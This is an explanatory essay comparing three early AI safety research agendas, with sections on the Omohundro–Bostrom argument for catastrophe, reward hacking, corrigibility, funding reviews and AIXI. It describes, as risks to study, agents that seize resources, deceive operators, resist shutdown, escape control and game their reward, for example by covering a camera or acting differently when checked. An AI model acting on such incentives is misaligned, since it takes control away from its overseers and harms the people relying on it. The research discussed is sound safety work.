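# The first technical research agendas on existential risk from AI: agent foundations, concrete problems and reward modeling

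## The three agendas and the concern behind them

Technical AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing harm nobody intended. Much of it deals with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its operators, users or people in general intend. Between 2014 and 2018, three groups of researchers each published an agenda of technical problems for the field to work on. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which poses mathematical questions about idealised reasoning agents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists five kinds of accident that machine-learning systems could cause. At Google's laboratory DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote *Scalable agent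 alignment via reward modeling*, which centres on one method: training a model to predict what a user approves of, and then training an agent to satisfy that model.

Readers often see the MIRI agenda, *Concrete Problems* and the reward-modeling agenda as responses to the same concern: existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. That reading is easy to defend for the MIRI agenda but harder to defend for the other two.

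### The argument for catastrophe

An agent, in this literature, is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. In a conference paper called "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) claims that even a robot built to play chess will be dangerous unless its builders design it very carefully. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting more of both. It also has reason to protect itself, and can do so by making copies of itself so that losing any one matters less. In the talk that accompanied the paper, posted on the same site as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on such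 drives as it learned and improved itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to systems smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Soares and Fallenstein rely on both authors. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. More resources help with nearly any goal. A capable agent therefore has an incentive to acquire them, including resources that people are using.
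2. An agent will usually fail to reach its present goal if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal. So it has an incentive to prevent both, and to deceive its operators where deception works.
3. People cannot write down everything they care about, and the goal they actually give the agent will leave something out.
4. An agent more capable than its operators can act on these incentives and succeed. It could acquire hardware, alter its own software or create further agents, until the operators no longer really control it.

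Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the third step with a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer. It steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but the second half of that sentence depends on shared human knowledge that the goal did not include. The system does not act out of malice. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history that would give it an inborn lust for power, compassion or sense of fairness.

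Soares and Fallenstein accept that a system this clever would understand what its designers meant, but they argue that knowing the purpose behind one's own design is different from sharing it. As they point out, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure to serve reproduction do not give up contraception. The analogy establishes this distinction but leaves open how often a real training process would produce an agent that understands its designers and ignores them.

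The first two steps describe what an agent has an incentive to do if it pursues a goal consistently and looks far enough ahead. A system that only loosely fits that description might acquire weaker drives or none. Omohundro allows for exceptional systems that would want to modify their own goals, and his warning about the chess robot applies to one built without special precautions. Each of the three agendas can be read as an attempt to work out what those precautions would have to be.

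### Authors, dates and problem lists

| Agenda | Authors and institutions | Published | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agenda | Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein (MIRI) | December 2014; as a book chapter, 2017 | Realistic world-models; decision theory; logical uncertainty; Vingean reflection; error-tolerant agent designs; value specification |
| *Concrete Problems* | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Dan Mané (Google Brain); Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford); Paul Christiano (UC Berkeley); John Schulman (OpenAI) | June 2016 | Negative side effects; reward hacking; scalable oversight; safe exploration; distributional shift |
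| Reward-modeling agenda | Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini, Shane Legg (DeepMind; Krueger also at Mila) | November 2018 | Amount of feedback; feedback distribution; reward hacking; unacceptable outcomes; reward-result gap |

The MIRI agenda is a single work that has had two titles. MIRI released it in the post *Our new technical research agenda overview* as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". In a July 2016 note on the same page, MIRI announced a new title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", for a Springer anthology due in 2017. MIRI was about to start a second agenda, on machine learning, and wanted to distinguish the two. In the 2014 opening, it "seems clear" that progress in AI will one day produce agents at or above the human level, barring catastrophe. The later opening makes this conditional on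 progress continuing, but the argument that follows is the same.

In the MIRI list, realistic world-models concern an agent that has to learn about a world it is part of. Decision theory is the study of what makes one of the agent's available actions the best. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, because working it out takes too long. Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. An error-tolerant design lets people correct the agent even after they have made mistakes in building it. Value specification is the problem of giving the agent the right goals.

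### The cleaning robot

The five items from *Concrete Problems* are easier to picture because Amodei and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The same robot can also help explain reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving scores.

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the robot takes an action, such as moving its arm, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In the more exact definition of Leike and colleagues, a policy maps the whole history of past actions and observations to a probability distribution over the next action. The reward function then supplies a number $r_t$ at each step $t$, and training adjusts the policy to make the accumulated reward as large as possible. A common version of that objective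 is the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

Suppose the designer awards the robot one point for every step at which its camera shows no mess. The robot can collect points by cleaning the office, but also by shutting off its camera or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Amodei and colleagues call the last two strategies reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A side effect is a different failure of the same reward function. For example, the robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster and the designer, who was thinking about dirt, set no penalty for knocking over vases.

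Sometimes the designer knows what the right behaviour is but cannot check it often enough. The robot should throw away candy wrappers and put stray cellphones aside. Asking everyone in the building about every object would show it which things to keep, but would also make it useless. This is the problem of scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when full human evaluation is too expensive or too difficult. The remaining two problems arise even with a correct objective, because the robot still has to learn. It may try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet, which is a problem of safe exploration. Or it may use cleaning strategies it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. This is a problem of distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it.

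Soares and Fallenstein mostly work with a more idealised agent with a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score. In a made-up example, the robot's utility function gives 10 to a clean office with the vase intact, 2 to a clean office with the vase broken, and 0 to a dirty office. The fast route always gets the office clean but breaks the vase half the time, so its expected utility is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$. The careful route never breaks the vase but fails to finish one time in ten, so its expected utility is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the robot takes it. If the designer forgets about vases and scores every clean office at 10, the fast route rises to 10 while the careful one stays at 9, so the robot takes the fast route. Omitting one detail reverses the robot's choice, and a better optimiser would make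 this mistake more reliably.

A utility function of this kind ranks states of the office. The camera-based reward function scores what reaches the robot's sensors, so a robot with its camera covered can earn full reward in a filthy room. Much of the MIRI agenda's work on world-models starts from this difference between the state of the world and sensor readings. Leike and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a good reward function by hand for a task such as running a business, so they replace it with a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would score behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* lists the challenges that follow from this choice. The model may need more human feedback than anyone can pay for, and it may misjudge situations unlike those in its training data. The agent may exploit the model's errors, or do something unacceptable before anyone can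 object. Even with a correct reward model, training may produce an agent that behaves as though it were optimising something else, which Leike and colleagues call a reward-result gap.

### The open letter of January 2015

A few weeks after MIRI released its agenda, prominent AI researchers publicly supported research on AI safety in an open letter. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research into how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It has since gathered more than 11,000 signatures. A longer document with almost the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), accompanied the letter. It gives many examples of worthwhile research but explicitly does not present them as a complete list.

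The early signatories came from both sides of what was then a fairly wide divide over superintelligence. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, names the Berkeley AI professor Stuart Russell, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz and all three co-founders of DeepMind, one of whom, Shane Legg, later co-wrote the reward-modeling agenda. It also names Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. The letter used the word "pitfalls", which was broad enough for people on both sides to sign.

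The letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, was more explicit about its own purpose. According to the campaign Stop Killer Robots, the institute describes its work as mitigating "existential risks to humanity", and it administered the $10 million that Elon Musk, another signatory, gave for grants to fund the research the letter called for.

### How openly each agenda names existential risk

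Soares and Fallenstein present the risk argument on the first page and base the rest of the paper on it. They warn of "catastrophic damage" from smarter-than-human systems that are not aligned with human interests, and they end with a call for work on "superintelligence alignment". Their main text doesn't use the phrase "existential risk", but it describes such a risk when it discusses superintelligent agents that take over resources humanity now uses and resist correction while doing so. They even define an "aligned" system as a smarter-than-human one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. A reader who thinks such systems are impossible, or centuries away, would lose most of the reason to work on these problems now.

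*Concrete Problems*, by contrast, is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They cite Bostrom's book as an example of public discussion about extreme scenarios, but write that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. Olah (2016) took the same position in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, and described the five problems as "minor issues today". On a plain reading, then, the paper is about small accidents involving things like vases and electrical outlets, with industrial control systems as a more distant concern.

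Some passages in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggest a concern with more serious risks. In discussing reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues note that an agent whose reward depends on a human could have an incentive to coerce or harm that human. They expect their work to help with both short-term and long-term risks, and they say the risk of "larger accidents" is hard to gauge but worth preparing for. The acknowledgements also list a Future of Life Institute grant to Christiano. This is weak evidence of such a concern, because he was one of six authors and the grant programme's founding letter had asked only for robust and beneficial AI.

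Amodei's account is much better evidence. In August 2016 he discussed the paper in an interview, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute. He had known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky for some time and found it thought-provoking. He said that if a system more powerful than humans had the paper's five problems, the result would be some of the scenarios that Bostrom describes, and he did not rule out that people would eventually face them. His difference with those who worked on these scenarios directly was "more tactical". He wanted problems on which a researcher could run an experiment, see what failed and try again. Amodei was speaking for himself, to an audience that cared about long-term risk, but he was one of the two lead authors and his account fits the paper's text.

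The omission also fits how AI researchers talked about risk at the time. Conn had watched that summer's White House symposia on AI, where many researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, and Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei attributed the paper's good reception to its concreteness and reported that even Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term fears, had praised it. So the omission looks like a choice of framing, and it allows someone who rejects Bostrom's scenarios entirely to accept all five problems.

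Leike and colleagues do not mention existential risk at all. They ask how to create agents that behave in accordance with "the user's intentions", restrict themselves to one agent and one user, and present the lack of good reward functions as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning in the real world. But they want methods that scale to agents with superhuman performance across a wide variety of general domains, which suggests an interest in more than everyday assistants. The undesirable incentives they say a solution must remove include preventing one's own shutdown, disabling containment measures and creating further agents that may themselves be unaligned. These incentives closely resemble Omohundro's drives, and Leike and colleagues cite his paper at that point. They also thank Bostrom, among some three dozen others, for detailed feedback, which shows contact but not agreement. The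 list of incentives does show that one piece of the risk argument, an agent's incentive to prevent its own shutdown, had become part of the engineering specification. The list omits the incentive to acquire resources, with which the argument begins.

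## How each agenda chose its problems

The three agendas share many concerns about how AI could fail, but they differ on which failures a researcher could usefully work on at the time. Most of the disagreement comes from their fairly explicit premises about what advanced AI will be like and how much anyone can learn about it in advance.

### Four criteria and a chess analogy

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that met four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for someone to make progress immediately, and uncrowded. It had to be relevant to aligned systems in particular, rather than to intelligent systems in general. It also had to be one that people could not safely leave for AI systems to solve later.

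Program verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, is crucial for reliable programs, but Soares and Fallenstein left it out because many computer scientists already worked on it. Computer vision fails the last criterion because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own vision started out poor, and most agents would have a reason to do so. Error-tolerant design passes because programmers should not ask an AI system to remove its own incentive to deceive them.

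The agenda's own topics fit the third criterion less well than the others. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like general AI theory, and that progress on them might help to build intelligent systems of every kind. They reply that the theory is probably necessary for building an aligned system but not for building a capable one. For instance, a system's reasoning about what would happen if it acted differently might be subtly wrong but still good enough for it to become superintelligent. Ordinary AI research might then never produce the correct theory, because nobody would need it to get the system working. This argument assumes that alignment needs the theory, which the chess analogy is meant to make plausible.

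In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine, and reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. Since no move in chess follows necessarily from the position, he concluded that no mere mechanism could play. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an idealised way for a machine to play chess. The machine would build a tree by listing every legal move from the current position, then every legal reply to each, and so on until every line of play ended. It would then work backwards from the finished games, counting a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. The full tree is far too big for any computer to build, but a practical program can look a few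 moves ahead and estimate the rest. Anyone who understands the full tree knows what the program is estimating.

Soares and Fallenstein want to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for computer chess. They think that before trusting a system, people should understand exactly what problem it is supposed to solve and why it solves that problem. The second question has to wait until somebody has a design, but they think people can study the first now. They say that application has often preceded theory, but claim that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come first.

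The analogy shows that an ideal nobody can build may still guide practical work, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could find such an ideal for general intelligence ahead of time. Shannon did not have to work out what winning at chess means, because the rules already defined it. In the MIRI agenda, defining success is still an open problem. Soares and Fallenstein ask what metric would capture how well an agent performs in the real world, and they consider the best existing proposal, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, insightful but too simplified.

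Soares and Fallenstein also had a reason to distrust testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves designs by variation and selection, that was meant to make an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when the stakes are high, extensive testing plus a gut feeling that the system will keep working is not enough. The example can also be read as a case for testing, since it took an experiment on real hardware to reveal the radio.

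### Problems that a researcher could test in 2016

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. They proposed experiments for each of their five problems. To study distributional shift, for example, researchers could train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and then check whether its confidence matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. Existing recognisers did badly on such recordings and were usually overconfident about their wrong transcriptions. A laboratory could run this test without having a view on superintelligence, and a fix would have had obvious practical value.

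*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also chose problems that were expected to matter more as AI improved, and it names three trends behind this. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent interacts closely with its environment, was becoming more promising. Agents and environments were becoming more complex. Systems were also gaining autonomy. A speech system that only makes a recommendation can do limited harm, but a machine that controls an industrial process may do damage that people cannot correct in time.

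Amodei and colleagues also favoured general problems. Knocking over furniture is bad in many tasks, so they thought a solution for a cleaning robot might transfer to a painting robot or even a factory controller. They therefore treated such damage as a problem to solve in general, instead of blaming each broken vase on a designer who forgot to penalise it. They included safe exploration and distributional shift even though both already had a sizable literature, and they reviewed that work at length to build on it.

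In the 2016 post that released its second agenda, MIRI said that the agent-foundations agenda and *Concrete Problems* followed opposite principles. The agent-foundations agenda starts with the least understood long-term problems, because these probably need the most work and could most change how researchers see the field. *Concrete Problems* starts with the long-term problems that apply best to present systems, because these are the easiest to connect with existing research. This is a fair summary, but the emphasis on "long-term" is MIRI's, as Amodei and colleagues also wanted work that would help with short-term risks.

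Choosing testable problems has a drawback, because a problem may change character in a much more capable system. The term "reward hacking" applies both to a robot that covers its own camera, which is easy to catch, and to an agent that knows when people are checking, which is harder to catch. Amodei and colleagues expected the fundamental challenges to stay the same and grow in importance. They may well be right, but an experiment on a 2016 speech recogniser could not establish that.

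### One method and two assumptions

Leike and colleagues picked a method first and then listed the obstacles to it as their problems, so their criteria apply to solutions. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a solution should be scalable, so that it keeps working as agents become superhuman. It should be economical, because developers have an incentive to build unaligned agents if aligned ones cost more or perform worse. It should also be pragmatic. Leike and colleagues aim for a "minimal viable product", much as physicists understand physics well enough to fly to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces. They want to be able to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones. This is a much weaker requirement than the MIRI agenda's. A new system could meet it and still be more dangerous than its predecessor if its capabilities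 had grown faster than its alignment had improved.

Leike and colleagues' first assumption is that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. In support, they point out that most people can learn what others want, and that machine learning can tell cats from dogs, a fuzzy distinction, given enough labelled pictures. Soares and Fallenstein had already used cat pictures to argue that a machine should learn values from data because nobody can write them down as rules, but they found the comparison less reassuring. Suppose the training data labels happy humans as good and needlessly suffering humans as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the agent may then start building animatronic figures. Nothing in the data distinguishes a happy person from a convincing figure, so more data of the same kind would not help. Leike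 and colleagues acknowledge that learned models do poorly on unfamiliar inputs and that small deliberate changes to an input can fool them. They consider these weaknesses relevant to the assumption but do not think they contradict it.

The second assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, a user can train an agent to do things the user cannot do, because the user only has to judge the results and the learning algorithm determines which actions led to them. Recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate an agent on a harder one, depends on this assumption holding at every step.

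Leike and colleagues support the assumption that evaluating results is easier than producing them with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. With known algorithms, finding a round trip by road that visits every town on a map exactly once can take exponential time in the worst case, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They admit that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since a bare "yes" gives the user nothing to check, and reply that the user can also ask for an explanation. But an explanation can be persuasive and wrong. The analogy is suggestive at best, because it relies on an exact test of correctness, and there is no such test for something like a business plan.

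A short argument also suggests that one method might deal with every bad incentive at once. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If $H$ is not empty, define a reward function that gives the agent a reward every few steps if its history so far belongs to $H$, and none otherwise. Leike and colleagues conclude that an agent with an optimal policy for this function will produce only behaviour from $H$. (Where chance plays a part, this also assumes that some policy can guarantee staying inside $H$.) So if aligned behaviour is achievable, some reward function brings it about. The argument proves little, because anyone who could write down this function would already know $H$. Leike and colleagues call the example trivial and say it leaves open whether a reward model can represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly,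 and whether the trained agent's behaviour will then be close enough to $H$.

### Where the premises conflict

The agendas differed in how much they assumed about the type of AI that would be built. Soares and Fallenstein wanted results that would hold whether smarter-than-human systems arrive in ten years or a hundred, which is one reason they study idealised agents. Amodei and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and expect similar issues in other kinds of AI. Leike and colleagues commit further to reinforcement learning. They claim that essentially all economically valuable computer work can be framed as reinforcement learning, so their setup can directly use a better learning algorithm. Experiments on today's systems are experiments on early versions of advanced AI if it develops from such methods, but a general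 theory is more likely to carry over if advanced AI develops from something else. MIRI hedged by planning in 2016 to spend about half its time on the second agenda, which it thought would help more if advanced AI came fairly soon and descended fairly directly from contemporary machine learning.

The agendas disagree less about proof and experiment than it seems. Amodei and colleagues praise a project that formally verified the whole US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but add that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. Two years later, Leike and colleagues were more hopeful, listing verification among the ways to establish trust in an agent and reporting that researchers had verified networks with more than a million parameters. But a proof shows only that a system meets a specification, so if the specification is a learned model of what people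 want, the proof's usefulness depends on how accurate that model is.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do first. Soares and Fallenstein think that people who evaluate practical systems before formalising the problem will have to rely on intuition. Leike and colleagues want to run experiments first, to find out how severe each of the challenges they describe is.

*Delegating safety work to AI.* Soares and Fallenstein accept that early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the research if people can trust that work, and they limit their agenda to what people need before handing it over. They think it is risky to delegate a task that nobody understands in theory. For example, people can ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, because probability theory defines what the machine is approximating.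 Without that theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence, and would have no clear way to judge the answer.

The reward-modeling agenda included delegation from the start. In one example from Leike and colleagues, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent helps the user judge whether the experiments are sound and the paper is accurate. The user relies on having trained each helper on a narrower, easier task, rather than on a theory of the whole task. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors shrink or accumulate along such a chain. The MIRI objection is strongest when a helper has its own reasons to mislead the user, because the user then judges the next agent with corrupted advice.

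### Matching problems across the agendas

Despite all this, the lists of problems overlap. MIRI published a chart that matches the topics of its two agendas with those of *Concrete Problems*. An equals sign marks two names for the same concept, and a tilde marks a similarity, which may be "very rough". Extending the comparison to the 2018 agenda, and adding a few rows that the chart lacks, gives roughly this:

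| MIRI agenda | *Concrete Problems* | Reward-modeling agenda | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domesticity (an incentive to have low impact) | Negative side effects | Side effects, as an incentive that the learned reward should remove | Close |
| Ambiguity identification | Distributional shift | Feedback distribution | Loose |
| Value learning | Scalable oversight, as a narrower version | Reward modeling as a whole | Close between the first and third |
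| Realistic world-models | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Loose between the first and the others |
| Corrigibility | Shutdown, briefly, under side effects | Off-switch problems | Close, but marginal in *Concrete Problems* |
| No counterpart | Safe exploration | Unacceptable outcomes | Close |
| Decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | No counterpart | No counterpart | None |

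Domesticity and side effects both concern an agent that should do its job and otherwise leave the world alone, but on very different scales. Amodei and colleagues introduce side effects with a robot that might knock over a vase. Soares and Fallenstein, writing about domesticity, ask what "low impact" could mean for a superintelligent agent whose memory is a physical object and whose behaviour influences its programmers, who then influence everything else.

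Ambiguity identification means finding questions the training data does not settle, such as whether animatronic figures count as people, and asking the operators about them. Distributional shift causes problems once the system is in use. A system that could recognise the limits of what it had learned would help with both.

Value learning and reward modeling both aim for a machine that learns from data what people want and then acts on it. They differ in what the machine scores. Soares and Fallenstein want it to judge outcomes in the world, so it must first connect its training labels to objects in its model of the world. A reward model usually scores the agent's observations and actions, so the agent could still raise its score by covering its camera.

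The last row of the table lists three of the MIRI agenda's six topics. Leike and colleagues did not take these up because they thought a gap would remain between formal solutions and the alignment of real agents. For the time being, they saw such solutions as "intuition pumps". They allowed that the formal tools might prove necessary for verifying agents that design upgraded versions of themselves.

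### Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, examined the MIRI agenda in detail as a potential funder. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy papers and results of the previous 18 months, with some preference for those by newer staff, and received five. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a system can reason about computations like its own. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, counts twelve reviewers: four of the funder's technical advisers, seven outside computer science professors and an outside graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about another 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

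Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar impressed its reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

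Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap. It made the smaller grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, since MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. It also wanted more varied approaches in the field, and its advisers and staff thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the alignment problem early and in detail.

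The outside academics helped to assess progress, while the judgement about relevance came from Open Philanthropy's staff and four advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, who had all just co-written *Concrete Problems*. It isn't surprising that people who had recently argued for experimental problems saw less value in theoretical ones. But Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. The sample contained nothing on corrigibility or value specification, so it is a better guide to MIRI's work on reasoning than to the agenda as a whole.

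MIRI (2016) found the criticisms generally reasonable, or thought it would take a longer conversation to resolve them. Its main reply was a new result, logical induction, about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Two papers that the outside reviewers considered unimportant had led directly to this result, so MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction. It suggested that either it had explained the work badly or the work's importance was hard to judge from the papers alone. MIRI had also predicted, with low confidence, that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the negative reviews are weak evidence against the agenda, but a funder would need some other way to tell whether the work was good.

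In the next review, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive assessment of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years. The advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In February 2019 it made a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

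### Can safety theory come before capable systems?

Open Philanthropy said its underlying intuition was that safety research is likely to be most effective when closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning. One could go further and argue that nobody can develop a theory of safety for systems that do not exist, because nobody knows which of their features will matter.

Soares and Fallenstein concede much of this. They say that most of the work of aligning real systems is "difficult if not impossible" to begin without a working design, and that their own research may turn out to be irrelevant. They reply that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will face certain problems, such as reasoning about consequences it has no time to work out in full, and that making no preparations would be riskier. This is a decent argument for doing some theory early, but it doesn't show that theory has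 to come first. A sceptic can also accept that every advanced agent faces these problems but expect training to produce agents that handle them tolerably well, as people do, without anyone having formalised them.

The objection would also apply to *Concrete Problems* if taken far enough, since that paper too draws conclusions about systems that nobody had built in 2016. But Amodei and colleagues could at least test their ideas on weaker, related systems.

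Soares and Fallenstein recommended developing the theory before building highly capable systems, but developers built the most capable systems of 2026 with deep learning and without the theory. That counts against any hope that the theory would be ready in time. It doesn't refute the claim that such systems are hard to align without the theory, because Soares and Fallenstein expected that capable systems could be built without it and based their warning on that possibility.

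### What all three left at the margin

All three agendas deal mainly with systems that do something their designers did not intend. Misuse is a different problem, because someone intends the harm. Amodei and colleagues mention it as "abuse" in a list of neighbouring topics, along with privacy, fairness, security and policy. They distinguish it from security, where an attacker fools someone else's system, such as one for face recognition. In abuse, the attacker controls the system, for example one trained to break into websites. The reward-modeling agenda offers little protection against misuse, because an agent that carries out a criminal's intentions is aligned under the agenda's definition.

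Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh the preferences of different users, and when the agent should disobey, though they call these questions obviously important. Soares and Fallenstein also set aside most of the philosophy, but they warn that total control over a superintelligent system would give a few people unprecedented power.

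Interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a trained model, is not one of the MIRI agenda's six topics. *Concrete Problems* gives it one line, under the name "transparency", even though Olah is a lead author and wrote or co-wrote two of the four works cited there. Leike and colleagues give it a paragraph, as one of five ways to establish trust in an agent after training, alongside design choices, testing, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They describe deep networks as mostly black boxes but are optimistic about early work such as plots of an agent's internal states and studies of what it attends to when making a decision.

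Interpretability has since become a major branch of safety research, and Olah went on to lead work on it at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Researchers can now identify many of the concepts a large language model represents and trace some of the steps it takes to reach an answer. They still cannot reliably determine a leading model's goals by inspecting it.

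## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

An AI system runs on hardware, and that hardware is part of the world the system has to understand and act on. Most mathematical theories of ideal reasoning instead treat the agent as separate from the world, connected to it only by a narrow channel. The first two problems in the MIRI agenda, realistic world-models and decision theory, are about how these theories fail when the agent is part of the world.

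### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting a sequence of bits. On each turn the predictor sees one bit and then estimates the probability that the next one will be a 1. It starts with every computer program that could be producing the sequence. A program $M$ that takes $\langle M \rangle$ bits to write down gets the weight $2^{-\langle M \rangle}$, so every additional bit halves the weight. This is a mathematical version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. After each turn the predictor discards the programs whose output doesn't match the bit, and it bases its next prediction on the weights of the programs that remain.

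Suppose that only two programs fit the sequence 010101. One is 10 bits long and prints alternating bits forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints only 1s after the sixth bit. The short program has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the long one, so the predictor gives a probability of 1,024 in 1,025 that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1, the predictor discards the short program.

No computer could carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs to run. But *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) explains that if any computable probability distribution generates the bits, the method's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities.

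In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent that also acts. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ on each turn and sends out an action $a$. At step $k$, looking ahead to a final step $m$, it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

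The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$, each of length $\ell(q)$, that would produce a particular history of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions when run on the computer $U$. AIXI multiplies that total by the rewards still to come. It then works backwards from step $m$ to the present, summing over possible observations and rewards and choosing the best action at each step. This is much like Shannon's chess tree, with an unknown world in place of the opponent.

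AIXI has small flaws even on the problem it is meant to solve. Soares imagines a button that takes away 1 point when pressed, gives 10 points a fixed number of steps later and takes away 100 points on the step after that. If AIXI's horizon ends between the gain and the 100-point loss, it will keep pressing the button forever. Soares treats this as a quibble, though, and says that if real agents faced the problem AIXI solves, building general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI.

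### Why an agent inside the world needs something else

Real agents face a different problem, partly because they are smaller than the world they reason about. Solomonoff's predictor works by containing every possible world, including the real one. Soares considers a limited version that looks only at programs below a certain length and runs each for at most $t$ steps per turn. Checking all those programs takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn, so any world that contains the predictor must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn. The predictor has ruled out all such worlds, and therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence.

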